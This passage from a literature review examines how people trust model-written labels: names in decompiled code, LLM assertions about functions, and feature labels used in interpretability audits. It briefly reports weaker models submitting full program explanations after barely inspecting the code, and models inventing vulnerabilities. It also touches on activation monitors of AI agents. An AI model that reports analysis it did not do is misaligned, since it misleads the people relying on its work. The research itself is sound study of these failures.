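The study covers only two programs and doesn't test decompiled C. Guzmán Lorenzo was the only person who scored the comments, and knew which names were wrong while scoring. If models treat names in decompiled code the same way, a mistake from an early round of naming could survive later rounds.

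### Descriptions that come from the describing model

Models that describe a neural network's activations can also rely on their own prior knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods in which one model answers questions about another model's activations. For comparison, they gave the answering model only the other model's input text. On six types of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, a Llama model given only the text answered 64% correctly. LIT, one of the two methods, also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. A good score on such questions therefore doesn't show that the answers came from the activations.

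The researchers then trained a target model on facts about invented people, so that the answering model couldn't know the facts in advance. When a person's country matched what one might guess from their name, LIT identified it 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts and trained the target model on those instead, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers fitted the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target model had learned, so the answering model was apparently guessing from the names.

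*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with a related method. The describing model's descriptions are sometimes made up, and it can be hard to tell whether they reveal something about the other model's processing or only recover the input text. The paper's changes to training made the describing model easier to use but only marginally more capable.

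Labels written from excerpts may have the same weakness, and the "days of the week" neuron that did not respond to "Thursday" could be an example. A model that is shown excerpts containing only a few weekdays can fill in the others from its training. A good score doesn't rule this out, since descriptions of features from networks with random weights can score about as well as descriptions of features from trained networks.

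## Overtrust: when analysts accept a name that the code contradicts

A wrong name does harm mainly when analysts act on it. An analyst who opens `decrypt_file` and sees that it encrypts loses only a minute. But in experiments, many programmers and reverse engineers acted on wrong names even when the contradicting code was on the same screen.

### Liking, trusting, relying and overtrusting

Researchers who study automation distinguish attitudes from behaviour, because people sometimes use labels they doubt and can like labels that don't help their work. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do.

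How much people trust a system is an unreliable guide to how much they rely on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisors, cites evidence that people may also accept advice despite reservations about the system. An analyst with thousands of unnamed functions and a deadline may well accept a model's names despite such reservations. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI assistance.

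Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance by what people do. Their example is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite having the information or expertise to reject it. Overtrust in labels is best understood the same way. It means relying on a label more than its accuracy justifies, and it shows when someone acts on the label even though evidence available to them contradicts it.

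| | What it is | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Preferring the artifact with its label | Ratings, or a choice between two listings |
| Trust | Expecting the label to be right | An estimate, made before checking, of how likely the label is to be right |
| Reliance | Acting on the label | Answers that change when the label changes and the code doesn't |
| Overtrust | Acting on a wrong label despite contrary evidence | A wrong answer that follows the label, from someone who could see and understand the code that contradicts it |

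Relying on a tool can be appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who accepts every name from a tool that is right 95% of the time will usually be right, but will also accept all its errors. An experiment can detect this only if it includes names that the researchers know are wrong. It also needs correct names, to detect the opposite mistake of rejecting them.

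People can trust a system the right amount on average, but too much on some tasks and too little on others. Lee and See call this low resolution, meaning that large differences in what a system can do produce only small differences in how much people trust it. Suppose a model nearly always names loop counters correctly but is usually wrong about data structures. An analyst who gives both kinds of name the same moderate trust will double-check counters unnecessarily and accept wrong structure names.

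Most experiments on AI advice differ from how people encounter labels. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential design, in which people typically answer a question, see the AI's answer and may then change their own. The share of disagreements in which they switch to the AI's answer directly measures reliance. An analyst who opens a renamed function sees the code and the names together, so there is no earlier answer to compare with a later one. Experiments on names compare people who saw the names with people who didn't. This can show that the names changed the answers, but not which individuals would have been right without them.

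### Forty people, four functions

The most direct test is *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 40 people with reverse-engineering experience: 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person. They emailed invitations to members of hacking-contest teams, since many students with this experience belong to one.

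Each participant read four decompiled functions, taken from a web server, an encryption library and a set of basic Linux tools, and answered two questions about each. The questions resembled those a reverse engineer might ask, such as what value a variable will have at a certain line or which argument serves a certain purpose. For each function, participants were randomly assigned either plain output from the Hex-Rays decompiler or the same output with variable names and types from DIRTY, the successor to DIRE. They could not use the internet.

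To estimate the effect on accuracy, Yang and colleagues fitted the model

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_{ij} + \beta_2 C_i + \beta_3 R_i + u_i + v_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly and $D_{ij}$ is 1 if they saw DIRTY's names. $C_i$ and $R_i$ are the person's experience in coding and in reverse engineering. The last two terms allow for some people being better than others and some questions being harder.

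The coefficient for DIRTY, $\beta_1$, was -0.074 with a standard error of 0.227. This means the names multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.93, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.60 to 1.45. If someone would answer a question correctly half the time without the names, their chance with the names could be from 37% to 59%. The study found no benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. People who had the names also took 26 seconds longer per question on average, with a standard error of 17 seconds.

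Participants still preferred DIRTY's names. They rated how much each argument's name had helped their understanding, on a five-step scale from "prevented" to "provided immediate", and scored DIRTY's names about one step higher than the decompiler's, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not rate its types significantly higher than the plain ones (p = 0.27).

### The swapped arguments in `postorder`

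One question produced a clear case of overtrust. The function `postorder` walks through a tree, a data structure whose items branch from one another, and calls another function at every item. Whoever uses it must supply three things: the tree, the function to call, and some extra information to pass along. Yang and colleagues told participants this and asked them to match each argument to its role. These are the two versions, slightly simplified:

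```
/* Plain Hex-Rays output */
__int64 postorder(_QWORD *a1,
                  __int64 (*a2)(__int64, _QWORD *),
                  __int64 a3)
{
  ...
  v5 = a2(a3, a1);
  ...
}

/* With names and types from DIRTY */
__int64 postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp)
{
  ...
  ret = (e)(cmp, t);
  ...
}
```

In C, `f(x, y)` calls the function `f` and gives it `x` and `y`. In the line `ret = (e)(cmp, t)`, `e` must therefore be the function and `cmp` the extra information. DIRTY's labels suggest the reverse, because `cmp` is a common abbreviation of "compare" and its type, `cmpfn234`, looks like a comparison function, while `void *e` could point to anything.

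DIRTY's three names would suit a function that searches a tree, because such a function needs the tree, an element to look for and a way to compare elements. DIRTY may have detected the tree and predicted the parameter names that usually go with one.

Almost everyone who saw the plain output matched the arguments correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got them wrong. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011). It would not meet the usual threshold for significance after correcting for eight questions, but Yang and colleagues had expected trouble with this question and had asked participants to explain their answers.

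The explanations fall into two groups. People who answered correctly had looked at how the code uses the arguments. One of them wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use". Another pointed to the call and noted that it was at odds with the types in the signature. People who answered wrongly had gone by the names and types. "The main giveaway is the naming", wrote one, who had also noticed that `cmpfn234` was defined as a function pointer and took this as confirmation. (Yang and colleagues list twelve participants in the correct group and eight in the other, with one person in both.)

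This fits the definition of overtrust well, since the labels were wrong and the line that contradicts them was in view. But the two versions also differed in their types. The Hex-Rays signature correctly showed that `a2` was a function, while DIRTY replaced that type with `void *`. Participants with DIRTY's version therefore had a misleading name and lacked a helpful type. Some might have failed even with neutral names, if they couldn't read a call through a pointer. A third version, with the placeholders `a1` to `a3` and no informative types, would have separated these effects.

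### Who trusted the types

Across all the questions, participants who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's types more highly than did those who answered correctly (p = 0.025). Yang and colleagues conclude that people who trusted the annotations were more likely to answer incorrectly, and recommend training reverse engineers to stay sceptical.

That is plausible, but participants rated how much a type had helped, which is closer to liking than to trust. They also gave the rating after answering, and someone who had noticed `cmp` in the wrong place would naturally rate it lower, so the low rating could result from careful reading rather than prior scepticism. The link between worse ratings and correct answers was also weak (a rank correlation of about 0.10), and for names it was not significant.

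The opposite happened on `twos_complement`, a function from the encryption library. People given DIRTY's version answered faster and were right more often, yet many said its types had hindered or prevented their understanding. Those who saw the plain version did worse, but none of them complained about the types. Users can evidently overrate or underrate a tool, so a satisfaction survey can't replace checking their answers.

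The other two functions show how wrong labels can slow down people who aren't misled by them, and when such labels do no harm. In `array_extract_element_klen`, which looks up an item by its key, DIRTY named the key's length `index`, and the real index appeared as `indexa`. It gave the name `ret` to a variable that the function never returns. An experienced reader recognises the expression `a1 + 8` as a position inside a data structure, but DIRTY replaced it with a field called `size`, although the field holds an address. Among people who answered one of the questions correctly, those with DIRTY's names took over three and a half minutes longer. Yang and colleagues suspect that these readers had to search the code to rule out what the names suggested.

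In `buffer_append_path_len`, which joins two file paths, DIRTY wrongly gave the first argument a type from an encryption library but correctly labelled the second as a string. The questions were about the string, and people with DIRTY's version did better on them. The average effect over four functions like these can easily be near zero even if particular names help or harm a lot.

### Why closeness to the original name didn't help

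Yang and colleagues tested whether people did better on functions where DIRTY's names were closer to the programmer's. They judged similarity using several automatic measures and ratings from 12 expert coders. Most of the measures had no positive relationship with correct answers. Jaccard similarity compares the letter sequences that two sets of names share, and higher scores went with fewer correct answers (a correlation of -0.22) and more time taken (0.52). Higher expert ratings of variable names also went with slightly fewer correct answers (-0.12). Only BERTScore, which compares meanings, had a significant positive correlation with correctness (0.23).

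These figures cover only four functions, too few to show that better names make people perform worse. Each measure can do little more than rank the four, and three of the measures have exactly the same correlation with time, 0.2568, presumably because they rank the functions identically. If the function with the most similar names also happened to have the hardest questions, similarity would seem to slow people down. Still, the study offers almost no support for the usual assumption that a higher similarity score means a more useful tool.

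The `postorder` example suggests one reason for the mismatch. If two correct names in a function swapped places, a measure that pools all the function's names would hardly change, but a reader would mistake each variable for the other.

The study has other limits. Every function fitted on one screen, came from well-written open-source software and needed no outside context, whereas malware authors often try to make their code hard to follow. Participants were mostly students, and none saw names written by a person, so the study can't show whether they would have believed a human's mistakes as readily. DIRTY dates from 2022 and is much weaker than today's language models, which would probably read the call in `postorder` correctly. Rarer mistakes would do less damage overall, but they would also give people less reason to check. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a later experiment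 in which reverse engineers worked with language models, also found that the extra names and comments were not associated with better understanding.

### Wrong names compared with no names

Yang and colleagues could not separate the effect of a misleading name from the effect of losing a useful type. Other researchers have directly compared misleading names with meaningless ones in ordinary source code.

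Avidan and Feitelson (2017) tested the effect of misleading names partly by accident in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*. They meant to measure how much good names help, and did not realise that some of the names were bad. They took six short Java functions from popular libraries, hid each function's own name and asked nine professional developers what the code did. Some developers saw the original variable names throughout. Others first saw the variables named a, b, c and so on. They had up to ten minutes to explain the function before the researchers revealed some of the original names, and up to ten more before the researchers revealed the rest.

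| Function | Time to a correct answer, original names | Time to a correct answer, letters first | Who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 min | 7–19 min | Nobody |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 min | 12.5–22 min | Nobody |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 min | 15–18 min | Nobody |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 min | 5–11 min | Nobody |
| `replaceChars` | Half the answers were wrong | 8–12 min | Two of the four who had the original names |
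| `abbreviateMiddle` | Similar for both groups | Similar for both groups | Two who had the original names |

Good names clearly helped. In `reverse`, which reverses part of a list, everyone who started with letters in place of names missed or misread a "-1" that leaves out the last position. The name `endIndexExclusive` drew their attention to it.

The names in `replaceChars` had the opposite effect. The function swaps individual characters, so replacing "el" with "ip" in "hello" turns every "e" into "i" and every "l" into "p", which gives "hippo". Four developers saw the parameter names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` from the start, and the names led three of them to assume an ordinary search and replace, which would give "hiplo". These three said the purpose was clear from the parameters and they only needed to verify it. One changed his mind after reading further, but the other two did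 not.

The developers who started with letters instead of names all got it right, even though they later saw some of the real names that misled another group. By then they had already worked through the code. Each group had only four or five people, so this could be luck, but it suggests that reading the code before the names offers some protection.

Nobody had chosen these names to deceive. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) uses this experiment to warn researchers that names which look fine to them may mislead the people they test. It also warns that people who recognise familiar code will expect it to behave as usual, even if someone has altered it. GPT-4 made the same mistake when it described the standard merge sort instead of the altered one. A reader may share the model's expectation and so have little reason to question the name it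 chose.

### A larger test with deliberately misleading names

*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 50 computer science undergraduates. In a supervised 75-minute session, each student answered 12 questions, each time giving the exact output of a short Python or JavaScript function for a particular input. The researchers prepared several versions of every function, including one with its original variable names, one with uninformative names such as `var_bc5a`, and one with real names taken from unrelated code. They also made versions with a scrambled order of execution, which were harder in JavaScript but not consistently harder in Python.

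| Language | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 43% correct | 21% | 26% |
| Python | 38% | 53% | 50% |
| Both | 40% | 39% | 38% |

Misleading names were about as harmful as uninformative ones, with accuracy differing by less than one percentage point overall. But with just over 100 answers for each, the true difference could be around 13 points in either direction. Removing the original names halved accuracy in JavaScript but raised it in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Python's original names led people to guess, and that people read the code more carefully without them. The experiment used only ten functions in each language, so quirks of particular functions could also explain the difference.

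The timing is more informative. Students took about 140 seconds on average with the original code and roughly a minute longer with the altered versions. For most versions, correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones, as expected if people who understand the code finish sooner. With misleading names, correct answers were slower than wrong ones in both languages. Among the slower answers, accuracy was higher with misleading names than in any other version. Students probably relied on the names when they answered quickly and on the code when they answered slowly, which matches the explanations that Yang and colleagues collected for `postorder`.

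The experiment probably understates the danger of a wrong label, for two reasons. First, the researchers drew the misleading names at random from a pool on a single theme, so a function similar to the Fibonacci sequence became `smoothArea` and its input became `_lastNSecs`. Names that fit the code so badly may have made readers suspicious, whereas a labelling model's mistakes usually fit the surrounding code. Second, students had to trace the program, because no name can reveal the exact output for a given input. An analyst who wants to know roughly what a function does can answer from its name without reading the code.

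The students answered only 36.5% of the questions correctly across all versions, and 16 of the 50 had no experience with JavaScript. Professional reverse engineers might handle bad names better, though bad names also misled professional developers in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment.

### Accepting a model's claims about code

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. Like a label, it makes a claim about what the function does, but it is precise enough for researchers to prove right or wrong. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong.

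The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, so about four in ten of the assertions they accepted were false. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Neither programming experience nor familiarity with language models predicted who would do well.

For a function that lists the items two lists share, without repeats, 92% of the programmers recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% identified the incorrect one as wrong. The incorrect assertion failed when the first list contained an item twice. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. The programmers could see the function and could have found the error by working through an example like this.

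Some of the assertions had comments explaining them in English. Comments did not improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Programmers did worst with comments that were true but left out a condition that the assertion imposes. They judged 54% of assertions correctly with these comments, compared with 63% with no comment, although that difference could be due to chance. They did significantly worse than with exact comments, and they were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Incomplete comments are much like labels that are true but too broad, and they seem to have made programmers more confident without making them more accurate.

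These results can't show that people defer to a machine, because the experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison. Kaufman and colleagues also point out that finding an error may be harder than confirming a correct statement. The programmers didn't always tend to accept assertions. For a function that matches parentheses, 82% rejected the wrong assertion, but 82% also rejected the correct one.

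Programmers who accepted a wrong assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught the error took 123, a pattern similar to the one in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. In a follow-up with ten developers who thought aloud, the developers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they usually worked through an example on which it would fail. But in 14 of the 18 cases where they did this, they already suspected an error and were using the example to confirm it, so people are unlikely to look for a counterexample to a wrong claim that looks right.

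## When labels aid understanding and when they replace it

Labels that sometimes mislead people can still be worth using if they are right often enough and save enough work. The experiments on wrong names can't show whether labels meet those conditions, because participants read a few short functions with the names already filled in, whereas analysts usually face a whole program and choose which functions to ask a model about.

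In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Zion Basque and colleagues found that novices worked much faster with a model, while experts hardly gained. Names that people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but names the model wrote were not.

### Two programs, one with a model and one without

The researchers first surveyed 153 reverse engineers. About two thirds said language models helped them only some of the time. The most common use, reported by 64%, was summarizing functions. Fewer used them to rename variables (28%) or functions (23%).

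Then 48 of these people, 24 self-described experts and 24 novices, each analysed two stripped programs of about 450 lines in the IDA Pro decompiler. They could read the programs but not run them. They had a model to help with only one of the programs, chosen at random. They could chat with the model, or right-click a function and ask it to summarise the function, rename the function or its variables, recognise a standard algorithm or look for security flaws.

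One program was a server that accepts encoded, compressed and encrypted commands, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each protected a secret file, and participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could read it. In the file manager, a flaw in the `show` command lets any user read a hash of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

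Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8, with seven points for particular discoveries and one for a fully correct solution. They calculated an "understanding rate" by dividing the score by the minutes taken, so someone who earned 4 points in 50 minutes had a rate of 0.08. In total, they recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 requests to the models.

### What novices gained

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without a model and 0.07 with one, a rise of about 98% in the unrounded scores (p = 0.03). Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices who had a model and experts, whether or not the experts had one. With 24 people in each group, this doesn't show that novices with a model performed as well as experts.

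The paper also gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the rise much smaller. That figure is probably an average over all the novices' sessions, because it is about midway between 0.04 and 0.07, and the scores printed beside it (4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices) match the averages over both programs, with and without a model.

A bigger concern is that someone who recognises two algorithms in ten minutes and gives up has a higher rate (0.2) than someone who solves the whole challenge in an hour (0.13). Five of the 14 points for particular discoveries were for naming standard algorithms, which models do well, so a novice could earn one of them by copying a name from the model's summary.

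Such a name is still useful for code like the server's decryption function. The function combines shifts, additions and exclusive-or operations with the constant 1640531527, and all its names are placeholders. Basque's conference slides show a model identifying it as the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), whose published code uses that constant. An analyst can check the match against the published code in a few minutes and move on. One novice said getting such functions out of the way left more time for the interesting parts of the program.

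A smaller experiment leaves it unclear whether less experienced people benefit. *REx86* (2025) reports on 43 students in a malware course who had three hours to work out what a specially written program was for. The success rate was 53% among students whose listing had comments by a model trained on assembly code, 31% among those with comments by the same model before that training, and 33% among those with no comments. These differences could be due to chance. Before that training, the model's comments were often vague, and it suggested encryption as the likely purpose of code that only rearranged bits, so it isn't surprising that those comments didn't help.

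### Standard algorithms and custom code

Basque and colleagues checked the function names that models and people gave, and accepted any name with the same meaning as the original, such as `handle_connection` for `handle_request`. This standard is looser than those of most benchmarks, which partly explains why the scores are higher.

| Functions | Models' names accepted | People's names accepted |
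|---|---|---|
| 13 that implement standard algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 others | 57% | 65% |

Across all 50 functions, that comes to about 64% for models and 65% for people. The paper calls the models' lead on standard algorithms significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, far above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. The 0.4 may be a misprint for 0.04, but if it is correct, the lead could easily be due to chance. The difference on the other functions was not significant (p = 0.82).

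The comparison may also overstate how well people name functions, because someone who doesn't understand a function can leave its placeholder alone, while a model asked for a name will nearly always give one. More than four in ten of the models' names for non-standard functions failed the test. Some of those were probably just vague, but the analyst had no easy way to tell which.

This difference between kinds of function may explain why experts' understanding rates hardly changed. With a model, they worked through TEA and three other standard algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast. On two custom functions they took at least three times as long, and they returned to one of them, a request handler, up to 14 more times. They may have chosen to use the time they saved on the harder code. Or the model's account of that code may have raised doubts they had to resolve. Yang and colleagues suspected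 the same when DIRTY's names slowed their participants down.

Afterwards, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that the model had helped them understand functions faster, so at least 20 of the 24 experts did. One expert called the summaries hit or miss but quick to read, with "Really high value when it got it right." That may be true of individual functions, even though analysis of the whole program was no faster.

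### Mistakes with and without a model

Twenty of the 96 written explanations described something the program didn't do. Ten came from people who had used a model and ten from people who hadn't. With 48 explanations in each group, the true rates could still differ by about 16 percentage points in either direction. The count excludes any wrong name that someone accepted but didn't mention in the explanation.

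EURECOM describes the research differently in its own summary, which says that people pursued false ideas introduced by the model in about 20% of sessions. But the 20% appears to be the share of explanations with any misunderstanding, and half of those explanations came from people working without a model.

The model did cause one kind of mistake, in which three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow in the server (a flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory). Each had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities and received a false report about a different function. They spent over twice as long as average on those functions, and according to Basque's slides all three submitted a wrong solution early. This was overtrust in the sense used earlier, because they had access to the code that contradicted the model.

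The slides report three invented vulnerabilities in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. This rate greatly understates how often the models were wrong, because it counts only false claims that ended up in someone's written solution. Participants also asked for vulnerabilities only 34 times, so three false reports is about one in eleven of those requests. At least one other person, an expert, rejected a false report, complaining that the model had described memory being used after its release when it wasn't. People who used the vulnerability feature more tended to score lower, although those who were stuck may have been more likely to try it.

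### Newer models on the same programs

Participants chose from models including GPT-4o, the default, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the earlier study, gave the same two programs to nine newer models, each working alone with IDA Pro. They scored the models' explanations on the seven particular discoveries and compared them with those of the ten people with the highest understanding rates on each program.

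| | Server (out of 7) | File manager (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. The earlier researchers had published the challenges, so they might have been in the newer models' training data. Even so, we can't assume that current models are still worse than people at naming custom functions.

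Weaker models sometimes explained programs they had hardly looked at, and someone who read only the explanation might not have known. In 12 of 17 attempts that scored zero, the model made at most two useful requests to the decompiler but still submitted a full explanation.

Doria and colleagues also gave the models each function's original source code instead of the decompiled version. The average score across the nine models rose by 0.80 points on the server and 0.58 on the file manager. The programmer's names may have helped, but source code also has correct types and cleaner structure.

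None of this shows what a person understands after reading a better model's labels. One expert in the earlier study worried that novices with a model would "reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on".

### Whether writing a name helps people understand

When a model was available, the average number of names, types and comments in a program rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. (These are increases of 56% and 63%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is at least 66%.) People who had more of these labels from the model didn't score significantly higher (p = 0.34), but those who wrote more of their own did (p = 0.01), whether they were experts or novices.

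Basque and colleagues suggest that naming is part of understanding. To name a function, an analyst has to commit to an idea of what it is for, even an imperfect one. Someone who writes `check_path`, for instance, has decided that the function tests a path rather than opening a file. If a model supplies the name, the analyst can skip that decision.

Psychologists have found a similar "generation effect", in which people tend to remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, cite an analysis of 86 studies in which the average benefit was 0.40 standard deviations. Many of those studies used simple tasks, such as filling in the missing letters of a word.

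The effect can reverse when the material is complicated. In one set of experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, novices learned geometry formulae better by producing them, but learned to solve problems with the formulae better by studying worked solutions. More expert learners benefited from producing the answers themselves. This is because a novice has to hold many connected steps in mind at once, while an expert can recall them as a single familiar pattern.

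If the same is true of reverse engineering, a novice may learn more from being told the name of an encryption routine than from struggling to find one, while an expert would learn less from being told than from working it out. That fits the finding that novices gained more from the model. But the learning experiments mostly tested what people could remember or do later, whereas a reverse engineer can still consult the code.

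Simpler explanations could account for the link between the names people wrote themselves and their scores. More skilled or careful analysts may both write more names and score higher. Without a model, experts wrote more names than novices, 54 against 41, though the difference wasn't significant. People also tend to understand a function before they name it, so the name may only record what they already knew. The link is with the total score rather than the score per minute, so people who worked longer would have had time to write more names and make more discoveries.

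The lack of a link between the number of model-written names and understanding is also weak evidence against those names. A single request can rename every variable in a function, so the number of names mostly reflects how often someone asked the model. People who are stuck probably ask more. The ten people with the lowest understanding rates asked about each function 3.43 times on average, compared with 1.71 for the top ten. Even if the names helped everyone a little, heavier use by people who were struggling could hide the benefit.

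Combining model and human naming looked more promising. People tended to have higher understanding rates when they asked the model for a summary and then renamed the function themselves (154 cases, p = 0.01). The same was true when they renamed a function after the model had renamed its variables, though this happened only 19 times. The researchers treated every name a person typed as that person's own, even if they had just read the model's answer.

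This pattern could arise because the model's summary gives people a start and choosing a name makes them check it, or because people rename a function only when the summary makes sense to them. Some may also have copied a word from the summary, which takes no understanding.

It is also unclear when analysts should ask a model about a function. Nine of the ten best performers with a model usually asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. That seems to conflict with Avidan and Feitelson's experiment, where people who read the code before seeing its names were less likely to be misled. But both findings could be true. Most summaries are right, so asking early can save time on average even if a wrong summary does harm. Good analysts may also just need fewer visits. Asking for a summary early and then choosing one's own name is a sensible habit, but it has not yet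 been shown to work.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by deciding at random who writes names. All participants would read the same unfamiliar functions for the same length of time, in one of four groups:

| Group | What people do |
|---|---|
| Own names | Read code with placeholders and name the functions and main variables |
| Borrowed names | Read the code with names that one person in the first group wrote |
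| Summary first | Read a model's summary, then write their own names |
| No names | Read code with placeholders and leave them unchanged |

Afterwards, the researchers would restore the placeholders and ask everyone what the code does, for example what it returns for a given input. Magin, Wache and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Evaluation of Software Understanding*, recommend questions like these over readability ratings. A tool could get a good readability rating by renaming `param1` to `server_address` even if the value isn't an address. They also recommend comparing every score with a baseline, which here would be the group without names, because a score means little if the questions were easy.

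If writing a name produces understanding, people who write their own names should do better than people given those same names. If good names help anyone who reads them, both groups should beat the group without names by about the same amount. If better analysts simply write more names, or people name only what they already understand, a group randomly assigned to write names should do no better than the group without names. The group that reads a model's summary first would show whether people still benefit from naming when a model has done part of the work.

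Some people would write wrong names. They might then defend those names and miss the line of code that contradicts them, or the effort of choosing a name might have made them look at that line. Comparing them with their partners, who were given the same wrong names, would show which effect is stronger.

An experiment on how much naming functions helps people should keep each person in one group throughout. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* cites an analysis in which the benefit of producing an answer was about twice as large when the same people produced some answers and read others as when separate groups did each. People who did both may have paid more attention to the answers they had to produce and less to the others. An experiment in which each person named only some of the functions could therefore exaggerate how much naming helps.

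Such an experiment would need many more people than the 48 who took part in this one. If the benefit were 0.40 standard deviations, the average in the learning studies, each of the four groups would need about 100 people, or 400 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing each person on several functions would reduce that number somewhat, but finding out whether novices and experts respond differently would require more people.

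## How people who audit neural networks use feature labels

Someone who audits a language model can't read all its features, so they mostly use the labels to choose which ones to read. An auditor who wants to know whether a model deceives its users might search a feature dictionary such as Neuronpedia for "deception" and "lying". They might also run the model on a suspicious conversation, list the features that fire and open the pages of the ones that look relevant. They then use the labels to interpret the conversation, and write a report for people who may never look at a feature. Anthropic's researchers used model-written descriptions this way in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, though those described whole activations rather than individual features. A wrong label can cause a mistake at any of these steps, often without anyone noticing.

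### Searching for features and choosing which to open

A keyword search of feature labels only finds a feature if its label mentions what the feature responds to. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes several features in Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini mislabelled. One, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fires on the word "exposure" in any context, including photography. Another, labelled "references to coffee", fires on the letters "coff" and therefore also on "coffin". An auditor who searched the labels for "photography" or "funerals" would find neither feature.

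When a search returns an irrelevant feature, the auditor can open its page and see that it is irrelevant. But if a search for "deception" finds nothing, the auditor can't tell from the search alone whether the model has no such feature or has one with a label about something else.

An auditor is less likely to miss a concept if several features represent it. If one label in five is too poor for the auditor to find the feature, and the errors are independent, the auditor will miss a concept with one feature 20% of the time and a concept with three features 0.8% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because similar features have similar excerpts and the same model usually labels them all.

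An auditor who starts from a conversation doesn't have to search for features, but still has to choose which ones to examine. Hundreds can be active on a single token, so even a short conversation produces a long list, and an auditor who skims it will tend to skip dull labels. *Beyond the Black Box*, by two researchers at the bank Barclays, lists the features that best predict whether an AI agent needs to use an external tool. For Gemma 3 27B, two of the top five are features that few auditors would open first, because their labels describe punctuation combined with numbers or common words.

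### When a wrong label looks like a discovery

Auditors of neural networks often use features to find out what a model represents but doesn't write. They therefore can't always assume a label is wrong because it doesn't match the model's output, the way a careful analyst concludes that a function's name is wrong when it contradicts the code. For example, a feature labeled "hazards" might fire on the word "exposure" while a model is helping someone choose camera settings. Seeing the word would explain why the feature fired, but an auditor who sees only a list of active labels may think the model detected a danger and didn't mention it.

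Steering can help check a label, and Anthropic's researchers used it this way in a 2024 study that Ronge and colleagues discuss. But a wrong label can pass this check if the researcher only tries prompts that fit it. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "hazards" feature, the model's advice on chemistry experiments no longer began with protective glasses, which seems to confirm the label. The photography prompt revealed the mistake. Suppressing the "coffee" feature made the model write "casket" and avoid "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. Someone who had only tried prompts about drinks could easily have missed that.

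Ronge and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. They also found labels that held up well. A different coffee feature fired on German and Japanese text about coffee, and a feature for regret and sadness had the expected effect when they amplified it.

### Labels as evidence in a report

The Barclays researchers want labels to help explain failures after they happen. Their monitor reads an agent's activations just before the agent acts, and predicts whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. They built one version that uses SAE features and another that uses raw activations. On held-out data, the raw version was better at predicting whether GPT-OSS 20B needed a tool (81.8% against 75.3%), and the gap was larger for Gemma (81.0% against 71.4%).

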